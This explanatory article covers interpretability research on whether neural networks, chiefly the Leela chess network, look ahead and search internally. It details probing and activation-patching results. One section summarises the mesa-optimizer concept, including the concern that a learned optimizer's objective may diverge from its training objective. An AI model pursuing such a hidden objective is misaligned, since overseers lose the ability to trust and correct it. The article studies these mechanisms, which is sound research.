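# Learned look-ahead and the evaluation of possible futures inside neural networks

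## What would show that a network looks ahead, evaluates and searches?

In learned look-ahead, a trained neural network uses an internal representation of a later action or state to choose its current action. In a conventional chess program, by contrast, programmers write the look-ahead by hand. The program tries a move, tries the replies to it, scores the resulting positions and plays the move with the best prospects, and anyone can follow these steps in its code. A neural network has no such code, because training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good without specifying how the network should produce them.

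Good output alone does not show that a network looks ahead, evaluates and searches, because many rules of thumb about the present situation might produce the same output. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the chess engine Leela with its search program switched off. The network alone still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The same question arises for a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, and for language models, which write a piece of a word at a time but can finish rhyming couplets.

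### Networks and the programs around them

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from the old ones, using weights, which are numbers fixed by training. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

A policy network maps a situation to probabilities over the next action. In chess, the actions are legal moves. Jenner and colleagues use "move" for a single turn by one player, which chess players call a half-move or ply. A language model is a policy network whose actions are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program appends each token to the text and runs the network again.

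Many game-playing networks have a second output, the value head, which predicts the result of the game from the current position. Leela's gives the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. A value head is not by itself evidence of look-ahead, because it scores the current position. An evaluator for search scores candidate futures (possible later moves, lines of play or words), and the network's choice depends on those scores.

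Leela and the language models share an architecture, the transformer. It keeps a separate list of numbers for every place in the input: every token of a text or, in Leela, every one of the 64 squares. This running list is the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds something to it. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update as a sum:

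stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the numbers at each place separately. Attention carries information between places. Each of a layer's attention heads computes a weight for every pair of places, which sets how much information one takes from the other. In a language model, a token can take information only from itself and earlier tokens, whereas in Leela information flows between squares in both directions. Because the stream is a sum of contributions, researchers can read or change a single contribution at one layer and one place.

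In external search, a separate program runs the network on many future positions. Leela normally plays with Monte Carlo tree search, a program of this kind that builds a tree of possible continuations. It uses the network's policy to choose moves worth trying and the value head to evaluate the positions they lead to, then passes these estimates back to the moves at the root. Internal search would do comparable work inside the network by generating several candidate futures and choosing among them by their scores.

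*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) uses "internal search" to describe a language model that learned to write out a search tree as text, including the candidate positions and their values. This kind of search is easier to inspect than any search inside a network that gives its move after one forward pass, with a fixed number of layers and no written steps.

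### Two moves and four replies

Suppose a player must choose between moves A and B, and the opponent then has two replies to each. The numbers are each outcome's value to the player, from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win.

| Move | One reply | Other reply | Worth against the better defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The opponent picks whichever reply is worse for the player, so A is worth min(0.2, 0.9) = 0.2 and B is worth min(0.5, 0.6) = 0.5. A searcher therefore plays B. Averaging the replies would not favor either move, because both average 0.55, and a player who counted on the opponent's mistakes would play A, hoping for the 0.9.

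A second network that has only memorised "play B" behaves exactly as the searcher does on this position, so we can't tell the two apart by watching them play it.

Changing the position might distinguish a network that searches from one that has memorised moves. If a small change to the board raises the value of the reply worth 0.2 to 0.7, A is worth min(0.7, 0.9) = 0.7. That is more than B's 0.5, so the searcher should switch to A. The memoriser will keep playing B unless it has also memorised the changed position. However, a large network with enough training may have rules of thumb that cover the changed position, and it would then switch to A without searching.

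A more telling test changes the network's activations and leaves the board alone. If the searcher holds the 0.2 somewhere in its activations, an experimenter can overwrite it with 0.7, and the choice should again move to A. The memoriser contains no such number. Raising the 0.9 to 1.0, or the 0.6 to 0.8, should not change the searcher's choice, because both minima stay the same.

### Reading activations and changing them

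A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a network's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. If a probe correctly predicts the opponent's best reply on positions outside its training set, either the activations contain that reply or the probe can compute it from other information in them. A powerful probe might compute the reply from an encoding of the board alone, so researchers use simple probes and compare the results with baselines. Jenner and colleagues trained the same probe on a copy of Leela with random weights. Barez and colleagues recommend training the probe on a control task with random labels and subtracting its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real task.

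Even a clean probing result doesn't show that the network uses the information. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, even though the task requires no planning.

A probe can rely on features that have little effect on the model's answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a probe for truth and falsehood in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The study split the model's activations into features (directions that each tend to stand for one concept) and removed them in groups of matched size. Removing features that weighed heavily in both the probe and, by a separate estimate, the model's answer reversed that answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on the size of the group. Removing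 features that weighed heavily only in the probe reversed it on 6% of statements, and removing random features reversed it on 1%.

Probes can also miss information that a network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in networks that count objects in images, swapping activations in the middle layers changes the answer, although probes recover little of the count there. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the information.

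To learn whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to interfere with that information. Activation patching replaces one activation with its value from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains the method to non-experts using a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt again with a single activation taken from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers Paris, that activation carried enough of the difference between the prompts to change the answer. The experiment doesn't reveal the parts of the network that both prompts need equally, such as whichever ones register that the answer should be a place.

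*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the direction of the swap matters too. Putting an activation from an intact run into a spoiled one tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Putting a spoiled activation into an intact run tests whether the behaviour needs it. If an output requires two components together, spoiling either one damages it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either component is enough, restoring one brings the output back, but spoiling only one does no damage. Some networks also contain backup components that take over when the usual one fails, so an activation may contribute to the behaviour even though spoiling it changes little. A patching result holds only for the kind of inputs the researchers used.

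Ablation, a blunter method, sets an activation or an attention weight to zero and measures how much worse the output gets. If the output gets worse, something there mattered, but the test doesn't identify what. An activation at the word "Colosseum", for example, may carry the sentence's language and topic as well as the landmark, and zeroing it removes all three. Amnesic probing, a more precise variant, removes only the direction that a probe reads and then measures how much worse the network performs.

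Steering adds a chosen direction v, scaled by a strength α, to the activations h, giving h + αv. The direction may come from a probe's weights, or from the average difference between activations in two kinds of case. Successful steering shows that a representation can influence the output, but not that the network relies on it when nobody intervenes. If α is too large, the output may be gibberish, and Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) label such cases "can't say" in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*.

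Even if a network's output stays fluent after an intervention, the result may not show how the network normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. In constructed examples, this activates hidden pathways and produces exactly the behaviour that the experimenter's hypothesis predicted.

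Jenner and colleagues give the size of such effects in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of a move. A drop of 1.5 in log odds lowers a move's probability from 50% to about 18%, from 90% to about 67%, but from 99% only to about 96%. A large drop is therefore a sign of influence, but the network may still play the same move.

### Five tests

The differences between the searcher and the memoriser can now serve as tests for a real network.

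1. A future is decodable. Before the network moves, a probe can read from its activations something that lies ahead, such as the reply worth 0.2 that would follow A.
2. The choice depends on that future. Patching or ablating its representation shifts the probabilities of A and B, and does so by more than the same intervention elsewhere.
3. Several candidates are present together. In a single computation the network represents a line of play that begins with A and another that begins with B, one of which it will not play.
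4. The candidates carry scores. Each comes with a quantity that tracks how good that future is for the player, low for the reply worth 0.2 and high for the one worth 0.9.
5. Changing a score changes the choice. Overwriting the 0.2 with 0.7 makes the network play A, while raising the 0.9 leaves it playing B.

Tests 1 and 2 together establish look-ahead, but a network could pass both by following only the line that starts with B, without ever representing what would happen after A. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they tested for look-ahead along one line of play and did not test whether Leela compares several lines.

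A network can pass test 1 without passing test 2, even when the decoded information does concern the future. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could decode an upcoming rhyme from the activations at a line break in large models from three families, but patching those activations redirected the rhyme in only one of the models they tested, Gemma-3-27B.

A network could appear to pass test 3 by accident. If it represents the line through A in half of the positions and the line through B in the other half, a probe run over all the positions will find both, even though no single forward pass contained both. To pass, the network must represent the candidates in the same forward pass, and they must amount to more than a list of legal moves.

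The difficulty with test 4 is that every policy network assigns a probability to every move. If that probability counted as a score, all policy networks would pass, including the memoriser. The score has to track how good the future after A is, and it has to be computed before the preference between A and B.

The same confusion can affect test 5. If an experimenter adds a direction that simply raises the probability of A, the network will switch to A even though the experimenter hasn't changed any evaluation. The prediction about the 0.9 helps distinguish the two cases. Directly raising the probability of A should work wherever in A's line the experimenter does it, whereas changing a score should matter only if it changes A's value against the opponent's best reply. A language model choosing between two rhymes has no opponent, and may simply pick the one with the higher score. Even then,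 slightly raising the score of a rhyme that is far behind should not change the choice.

### The definition of an optimizer

Much of the interest in these questions goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective function that the system represents explicitly. They call a trained network that fits this definition a "mesa-optimizer", and they worry that its objective may differ from the one that guided its training.

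The definition depends on a system's internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the optimizing. A tabular model, which learns the right output for each input separately, never qualifies, however well it plays. It is the memoriser from the two-move example, extended to every position. At the other extreme, Hubinger and colleagues cite TreeQN, a reinforcement-learning agent whose designers built a tree search over internal states into the network.

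The search through a space of options requires passing test 3, the represented objective requires passing test 4, and selection by that objective requires passing test 5. The match is imperfect because a network might pass test 4 even if it scored the lines after A with one rule of thumb and the lines after B with an unrelated one. An explicit objective suggests a common standard that the network would apply to both moves and in other positions.

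The definition of an optimizer does not require the options to lie in the future. A network that measured A and B against an objective without representing any reply would be an optimizer but would fail test 1. Conversely, a network that follows a single line of moves far ahead and plays the first move in that line passes tests 1 and 2 but is not an optimizer.

Hubinger and colleagues concede that optimization has no general and precise definition, and the hard cases involve computation close to the network's output. An image classifier gives every label a number and returns the label with the highest. Read very literally, this is a search over outputs by score. They hold that image classifiers do not in general perform optimization, so they must mean something more by the term. How much more is a matter of judgement, such as whether comparing two candidates counts as a search, or whether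 an estimate that reaches only as far as the next reply counts as an objective.

Chess was one of the domains where they thought a learned optimizer was plausible. They argued that a network that played chess well without external search would probably have to learn something like its own tree search. Leela's policy network does play well without external search, although it learned by imitating the results of such a search.

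## Does Leela's choice of move depend on moves it has not yet played?

In one of the puzzles Jenner and colleagues gave to Leela, White wins by sacrificing a knight. The knight moves to g6 and checks the black king on h8. White's queen covers g8, so the king can't step aside, and Black's only reply is to take the knight with the pawn from h7. That capture opens the h-file, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4 to deliver checkmate.

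Without the later rook move to h4, the knight move would lose a knight. Leela's policy network still plays the knight move after a single forward pass. If the network looks ahead here, its activations represent the rook move, and the probability of the knight move depends on that representation.

Jenner and colleagues number the moves of the principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. In this puzzle, the first move is the knight to g6, the second is the pawn capturing the knight, and the third is the rook to h4. A move's source square is where the piece starts, and its target square is where it lands. The target square is g6 for the first and second moves and h4 for the third.

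### The network and its training

The version of Leela in these experiments has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about as many as GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Its residual stream has 768 numbers for each square. Each layer has 24 attention heads, for a total of 360. The MLPs are smaller than in most transformers, so the network relies more on attention.

The input records which piece stands on each square, which side owns it, and details such as castling rights. For every square it also marks the squares that some piece could reach from there in one move. The network is therefore given some information about how pieces move, but no future positions. Leela normally receives the preceding positions too. Jenner and colleagues trained their copy a little further to work without them, because they wanted to alter thousands of boards and could not easily invent a history for each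 one. The retrained copy played as strongly as the original.

The policy head computes a move's score, or logit, using only the final activations at the move's source and target squares. One small network turns the source's activations into a list of numbers, a second does the same for the target's, and the logit is the sum of the products of matching entries. A softmax then converts the logits of all legal moves into probabilities. Information computed at h4 can therefore change the knight move's logit only if attention carries it to g6 or to the knight's starting square.

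The value head combines activations from all 64 squares. Both heads read from the same 15 layers.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how such a network learns. The training games come from self-play in which Monte Carlo tree search picks every move. The search program visits promising moves more often than poor ones, and training turns its visit counts into target probabilities:

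π(a) = N(a) / Σ N(b)

Here N(a) is the number of visits to move a, and the sum runs over all legal moves b. If 540 of a search's 600 visits went to one move, its target would be 0.9. Training adjusts the policy head's probabilities p(a) to reduce the cross-entropy −Σ π(a) log p(a), which is smallest when p equals π. The value head learns from the final result of each game. The copy that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from searches that used an earlier network. *Chessformer* (2026), which covers newer Leela networks, describes the process as distilling a search-augmented version of one model into another.

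A target of this kind combines hundreds of evaluations of future positions into one set of numbers. Training requires the network to match these numbers but does not constrain how it does so. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) makes the same point about a later Leela network, which only imitates the statistics of recorded searches.

Strong play is poor evidence that Leela searches internally, because Leela may only have learned which moves a search tends to favour in positions that look a certain way.

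### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles extracted automatically from human games. Each puzzle has a single winning move and a principal variation of at least three moves. Many are easy to solve by pattern matching, and the first results on these puzzles were noisy, with effects that were often small.

They got cleaner results once they brought in a second network, Little Demon 2, which has only 390,000 parameters. A puzzle stayed in the set if it met three conditions:

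- Little Demon 2 gives none of the player's moves in the principal variation more than 10% probability.
- Leela gives each of those moves at least 50%.
- Little Demon 2 gives the opponent's reply at least 50%.

The first condition removes puzzles that a simple network can handle. The other two ensure that the researchers know which future to look for. If Leela failed a puzzle, it might have followed any of many wrong lines, and if the opponent had two good replies, the third move would depend on which one the opponent chose. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. Jenner and colleagues set the thresholds by looking through a few puzzles by hand and did not tune them to their experimental results. The filter uses only the outputs of the two networks, so it does not select for any particular mechanism inside Leela.

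Activation patching also needs a second, corrupted board for every puzzle. A very different board would change activations almost everywhere, and the experiment would reveal little about look-ahead, so Jenner and colleagues wanted a small change that ruins the winning move for a reason that simple rules don't capture.

For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred altered boards by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. It kept only the boards that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10%. It discarded those that lowered the move's log odds in Little Demon 2 by more than 0.2, since such changes often spoil the move in an obvious way, for instance by placing an enemy pawn that attacks the target square. It also discarded boards that were much better for the player than the original, because these tend to contain some other excellent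 move. From the rest, it picked the board on which Little Demon 2's move probabilities changed least.

In the knight puzzle, the corruption is on h6, between h4 and the king on h8. A pawn there would block the rook's check, so the knight sacrifice would achieve nothing.

### The target square of the third move

Jenner and colleagues ran Leela on the original board and on the corrupted one. They then reran the original board, replacing one square's activations after one layer with those from the corrupted run, and measured how much the log odds of the winning move fell. This tests whether Leela's choice depends on the information at that square. They repeated the procedure for every square and layer.

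In the knight puzzle, three squares matter in turn. In the early layers, the largest effect comes from h6, as expected, because the two boards differ only there and the difference has had little chance to spread. In the late layers, it comes from g6, which is also expected because the policy head computes the knight move's logit from that square.

In the middle layers, however, the most important square is h4. The two boards are identical at h4, and White's rook is still on d4 in both. The activations at h4 can differ between the runs only if attention has carried information about h6 there, directly or through other squares. The probability of moving a knight to g6 then depends on that information.

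The same holds on average across the whole puzzle set. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowers the log odds of the winning move by 1.88, enough to take its probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues found the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the corrupted square and the targets of the first and third moves. These maxima average 0.55, which would lower a probability of 50% to about 37%. This comparison favors the other squares, because the researchers pick the one with the largest effect in each puzzle after measuring them all. If the third move's target were just one of several generally important squares, its effect would be unlikely to exceed the others by so much.

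The squares of the second move, the opponent's reply, are not comparably important. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why. Two possible reasons they give are that the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, and that suppressing the opponent's best reply need not make the first move look worse. The second reason fits the two-move example, where deleting the best reply to a move could raise the searcher's evaluation of that move but never lower it. They also have no firm explanation of why the information is mainly on target squares rather than source squares.

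### The attention head that connects h4 to g6

The policy head doesn't read h4 when it scores the knight move, so something must carry the information from h4 to a square that it does read. To find out what does this, Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each attention head in turn. One head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), had a much larger average effect than any other.

L12H12 has one weight for each ordered pair of squares, or 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights in total. In each pair, one square (the query) receives information from the other (the key). In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest weight is the one with the first move's target as the query and the third move's target as the key. In the knight puzzle, that weight affects how much information g6 receives from h4.

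Jenner and colleagues then set only this weight to zero, out of the roughly 1.5 million attention weights the network computes for each position. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights of L12H12 together had a much smaller effect.

Patching the third move's target square has large effects around layers 10 and 11, and after layer 12 patching the first move's target has the larger effect. This also fits the role of L12H12, a head in layer 12 that Jenner and colleagues describe as moving information "backward in time". They mean time in the game, because the head moves information from the square of a later move to the square of an earlier one. The forward pass still runs through its layers in the usual order.

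The 10% figure also shows that this explanation is only partial. In most puzzles, setting the weight to zero lowers the winning move's log odds by less than 1.5, and the move often remains Leela's first choice. Either other heads carry the same information in those puzzles, or the choice depends less on the third move. Jenner and colleagues think other heads may well be involved.

### Heads that follow the moves of a piece

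Information that a rook can reach h4 is of little use unless the network also represents what the rook would do there. Jenner and colleagues looked for this in attention heads whose weights resemble the legal moves of one type of piece. In a rook head, for example, each square exchanges information mainly with squares along its row and column. They inspected attention patterns by hand and identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers. They found weaker signs of such heads for other pieces and left them out. Leela may handle queens by combining rook and bishop heads.

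The experiment blocks information leaving the third move's target square, but only in the heads for the piece that makes that move. In the knight puzzle, the experimenters would zero every weight in the rook heads that carries information from h4 to another square, except d4, where the rook starts. The network could then still represent the rook's move from d4 to h4, but the rook heads could no longer carry information from h4 to the king's square.

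The knight puzzle only illustrates the method, because it ends in mate on the third move. For the measurement, Jenner and colleagues used puzzles whose principal variation continues past the third move, leaving further consequences of that move to work out.

In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5. The researchers also blocked information from the same square in the heads for other piece types, and information from a random square. Neither had much effect. The comparison between piece types is more informative because it shows that the effect depends on which piece will arrive. In the knight puzzle, no rook stands on h4 when Leela chooses its move, so there is no obvious reason why a rule about the pieces now on the board would use the lines along which a rook could move from that square.

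This ablation has the most widespread effect, but it is less precise than zeroing a single weight because it removes many weights in more than 20 heads at once. Jenner and colleagues accept that these heads probably serve simpler purposes as well, and losing those may cause some of the damage.

The interventions also affect the value head. Jenner and colleagues repeated their measurements using the log odds of winning the game instead of the log odds of the winning move, and found the same overall pattern. The attention head L12H12 was about as important as before, and interfering with it lowered the log odds of a win by 0.49, although another attention head, L14H3, now stood out more. The researchers expected this similarity because the policy and value heads share almost all of the network. The similarity is not evidence of an internal evaluator, because the policy head does not take the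 value head's estimate as an input.

### Reading the third move with a probe

The interventions locate important information on the third move's target square without establishing that the information identifies the third move. Jenner and colleagues tested this with a probe whose form they copied from L12H12. The probe takes the first move's target, t₁, from Leela's own output and gives every square y a probability of being the third move's target, t₃:

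P(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of [ (U h_y) · (V h_t₁) + c ]

In this formula, h_y is the list of 768 activations at square y after a given layer, and h_t₁ is the list at the first move's target square. U and V are matrices that shrink each list to 32 numbers. The dot multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and c is a learned constant. The softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Jenner and colleagues call the probe bilinear because the score is linear in each list separately.

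A second probe of the same form, with its own matrices, starts from the third move's target square and predicts that move's source square. In the knight puzzle, the first probe starts from g6 and should give h4 the highest probability. The second should then start from h4 and predict d4.

Jenner and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the remaining 30%. Accuracy mostly rose through the network and peaked after layer 12, where the probe picked the right target square in 92% of the puzzles. On a copy of Leela with random weights, the same kind of probe reached 15%. A uniform guess among 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time, so even the random network preserves some usable information about the board. Sandmann and colleagues later rebuilt the puzzle set with the same criteria and got 23,601 puzzles. Their probe reached 90%.

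The result is stronger because each of the probe's scores depends on the activations of only two squares. The probe can't work out the third move by itself from facts across the board, so the network must already have done most of that work. The baseline is less conclusive, since a random network lacks not only information about the third move but also everything else that training produces, such as a record of which squares are under attack. A trained network without any look-ahead would be a fairer comparison, but nobody has one of similar strength.

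In December 2024, Jenner said in the podcast episode *38.3 - Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (Filan, 2024) that he would worry about any claim about the mechanism that rested on the probe alone. The probe clearly concerns future moves, but its evidence is only correlational. The interventions provide causal evidence, which needs interpretation before it counts as evidence of look-ahead. The researchers also tried to combine the two methods by subtracting the probe's direction from the activations. This often hurt Leela's play, but so did random changes. They have no result in which adding a direction from the probe makes Leela switch to a different move.

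The case for look-ahead therefore rests on two kinds of evidence that point to the same squares. After layer 12, a simple probe can find the third move's target square, the choice of the first move depends on the activations on that square, and attention head L12H12 connects it to the first move's target. With this evidence, Leela passes the first two tests on many of these puzzles, although a network that had learned the whole mating pattern might also need to represent whether the rook can use h4.

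### Selected positions and an unknown algorithm

Jenner and colleagues chose positions where look-ahead should be especially useful, and they do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. They report, from informal observation, that the mechanisms are much less common in random positions. Much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions, which add up over a game, and the experiments provide little evidence about how it makes those decisions.

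The filter also favoured sacrifices like the one in the knight puzzle. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures the piece that just moved there. When the two moves land on different squares, the effects are generally much weaker. For L12H12 the comparison reverses, and zeroing the other 4,095 weights does more damage than zeroing the one that connects the third move's target to the first move's. The head may have a different function in those positions.

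In most of the puzzles, the first and second moves have the same target square, so L12H12 might be sending its information to the second move's target instead of the first's. Jenner and colleagues checked this on the puzzles where the two targets differ. Cutting the connection from the third move's target to the second move's target had an even smaller effect than cutting the connection to the first move's target, so the first move's target is probably the one that matters.

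Even among the selected puzzles, some show practically no effect. Jenner told Filan that the researchers had looked at some of these by hand and could often explain them, but that readers need not find this convincing. He guesses that Leela always does some look-ahead, and that in many positions simpler rules are already enough to choose the move. Where there is an effect, it is often large, and a small intervention may lower the probability of Leela's first choice from 50% or 60% to around 10%. Still, look-ahead influences the choice but does not always determine it, since Sandmann and colleagues found puzzles in which the last layers override a solution that look-ahead supports.

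How Leela computes the future move is largely unknown. In the interview with Filan, Jenner described two algorithms that would both fit the results. The network might start from a desirable later move, such as the rook's mate on h4, and look for a first move that prepares it. Or it might consider several possible first moves and evaluate each by its best continuation. Only the second would be an ordinary search over first moves. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) recovered the look-ahead in an example from a newer Leela network and traced a more complete chain of computation behind it. A single example is not enough to show which algorithm the network uses in general.

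Jenner and colleagues point out a third, even simpler possibility, which is that Leela could follow one promising line and, if it turns out badly, fall back on a move that generally looks safe. Their experiments can't exclude this because they all follow only the principal variation. However, in *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, Cruz (2025) reports evidence that Leela considers alternative lines and looks up to seven moves ahead.

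## How far ahead does Leela look, and is it calculating or recognising patterns?

The experiments on the knight puzzle and others like it followed Leela's line of play as far as the third move. In *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, Cruz applied the same methods to the same copy of the network and followed the line to the fifth and seventh moves. The count includes both players' moves, so the third, fifth and seventh are Leela's next three turns after the current one.

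A network that represents a line of future moves may have calculated it move by move, or it may have recognised a familiar pattern that takes several moves to play out. Both processes should leave traces of later moves in the activations, so telling them apart depends on the details of those traces.

### A code for types of puzzle

Jenner and colleagues had already found stronger effects in puzzles where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. To study such differences, Cruz gives each puzzle a code with one digit per move. The digit stands for the move's target square, so moves to the same square share a digit, and a move to a square not yet targeted in the line gets a new one.

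In the knight puzzle, the knight goes to g6 (1), the pawn captures it on g6 (1 again) and the rook goes to h4 (2), so the code is 112. If Black's reply had landed on another square, the code would be 123. In a 122 puzzle, the reply lands on a new square and the player captures there on the third move of the sequence.

Longer lines have longer codes, with one digit for each move. In a 11223 puzzle, the opponent captures on square 1 and then on square 2, and the player makes the fifth move of the line to a third square. In a 11233 puzzle, the opponent's second reply lands on square 3 and the player captures it there.

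### The fifth and seventh moves

Patching the fifth move's target square lowers the log odds of the winning first move in most types of five-move puzzle. The effect is large for 11223, smaller for 11234 and barely visible for 11233. Cruz relates this to the last three digits, since 223 has the same shape as 112, and 233 the same shape as 122. The effect of patching the third move's square follows the same order. It is largest in 112 puzzles, smaller in 123 and smallest in 122. The shape of the exchange seems to matter in the same way at both distances.

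Cruz collected about 2,200 new puzzles to test the seventh move and found much weaker evidence than for the fifth. Patching the seventh move's target square has a small effect, and the order of the puzzle types holds only in part. In puzzles of type 1123456, a probe for the seventh move's square does only slightly better than the same probe on a copy of Leela with random weights. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

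The choice of puzzles may explain some of the weakness. The filter kept only puzzles where Leela gave at least 50% probability to each of the first three moves in the line, but it set no threshold for later moves. In some puzzles Leela may have favoured a different continuation, and a probe trained on the official solution would count as wrong.

In puzzles of type 12345, probes can decode the opponent's replies (the second and fourth moves) from the activations with high accuracy, although the fourth move is harder to decode than the fifth. But patching the squares of these replies has no large effect in any type of puzzle where they can be separated from the player's own moves, so there is no direct evidence that Leela's choice depends on them. This is some reason to doubt that Leela calculates, because how good a move is depends on the opponent's best reply. However, the network may use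 the replies early on and pass the result to other squares, which patching a single square could miss.

### Where L12H12 matters

L12H12, the attention head that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square, matters mainly in three-move puzzles of type 112. Patching it there lowers the log odds of the winning move by 0.73, the largest effect of any head on any three-move type. In types 122 and 123, no single head has a strong effect. In type 111, where all three moves land on one square, two heads in layer 11 matter more than L12H12.

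In five-move puzzles of type 11223, head L12H12 carries information from the fifth move's square to the squares of the first and third moves. In type 11233, it mostly connects the third move to the first, which is its known role. Patching a neighbouring head, L12H17, has a strong effect in some types where patching L12H12 has little, such as 12223. L12H12 also matters more in lines that lead to checkmate, while L12H17 matters more in other lines.

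These results partly support both accounts. L12H12 responds to the same shape of exchange whether it occurs in moves one to three or moves three to five, and slightly in moves five to seven. This looks like a reusable mechanism, which would be inefficient in a network that stored each combination separately. But a general procedure for working through moves would probably not depend on whether two pieces land on the same square. Cruz's rule about shapes also has exceptions. In type 12334, it predicts that L12H12 will mainly carry information from the fifth move, but the head mainly carries information from the third.

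### Two lines in the same position

All these puzzles have one clearly best line. To find out whether Leela considers alternatives, Cruz searched Lichess's four million puzzles for positions where Leela gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. After either move, it also had to give the reply and the next move a probability of at least 70% each. The two lines, A and B, had to use four different squares for their first and third moves, and neither could be a quick checkmate. Only 609 puzzles met these conditions.

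Cruz then patched one square at a time, using corrupted boards on which both first moves were still legal but much less attractive. As expected, disturbing the first square of line B raises the odds of the first move of line A. Disturbing the third square of line B often raises them too, even though no piece in line A lands on that square. The same holds with A and B exchanged.

The lines therefore compete, but the softmax produces part of this competition automatically. Suppose Leela gives A and B 45% each and all other moves 10%. If disturbing B's third square lowers B's logit by 0.5 and changes nothing else, the softmax reduces B to about 33% and raises A to about 55%. The network need not have compared the two lines before that. The result shows that information on B's third square supports B's first move, even in positions where A is equally attractive.

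The results of ablating head L12H12 fit this reading. When both lines have the right shape, the head carries information from each line's third square to the same line's first square, and little passes between the lines. Lin and colleagues found a similar separation in a newer Leela network. For each of the two likeliest moves in a position, they selected the 100 internal features that most influenced that move's probability. On average, the two sets shared about 13 features, or 7% of the distinct features across both sets. Some separation is expected, since the policy head reads only a move's own two squares, and many of the features describe the present board.

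Cruz's result makes it likely, but doesn't quite establish, that Leela holds several candidates at once, as the third of the five tests requires. The published curves are averages over groups of 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles, and a group could mix puzzles in which Leela followed only line A with others in which it followed only line B.

The experiment provides no evidence that each line has a score. Patching replaces all 768 numbers on a square, and these may encode which pieces can reach it, which pieces defend it and whether a check from there would work. Any of this information could support a first move without measuring how good the resulting position is. To find a score, an experimenter would need to compare lines that differ in value, say one that wins a rook and one that wins a pawn, and find a quantity in the activations that varies with that difference.

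Jenner described a more suggestive test to Filan. In a few puzzles that the researchers set up themselves, two different first moves lead to checkmate. When they interfered with one of these moves, the network's evaluation stayed high. When they interfered with both, it fell by more than the two separate effects combined. A search that takes the maximum over its options would behave this way, because the other winning move would keep the maximum high. A detector for checkmates that either pattern can activate would also behave this way. The researchers never ran the test systematically, because they had no easy way to find many suitable puzzles.

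### The objection from patterns

A commenter on Jenner and colleagues' post about their results argued that even "look-ahead" is too strong a term. In the commenter's view, Leela recognises multi-move patterns, and the knight puzzle shows how it might learn one.

During training, the network first learns that sacrificing a knight on g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. At this stage it also plays the sacrifice in positions where the sacrifice fails. With further training it learns exceptions, such as when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or when a black knight on g2 guards h4. Eventually the network has a detailed list of conditions for this one combination.

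Such a network must represent whether the rook can use h4, and this information must reach g6 before the policy head scores the knight move. Patching h4 or cutting the connection between the two squares would therefore damage the network's choice of move. The commenter concluded that these methods cannot distinguish pattern recognition from look-ahead even in principle, because both need the same information in the same places. The two differ in how the network obtained that information. A general look-ahead procedure would apply what the network had learned about bishop moves to a new combination, whereas a pattern recogniser would account for the bishop's defence only after training on examples of it.

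The objection is strongest against the patching results and weaker against the piece-specific heads, where the damage depended on which piece would arrive on the third move's square. A pattern recogniser could also use those heads, but only if its patterns shared components that represent where a piece could go next, which would make the two accounts more alike.

### A test on composed problems

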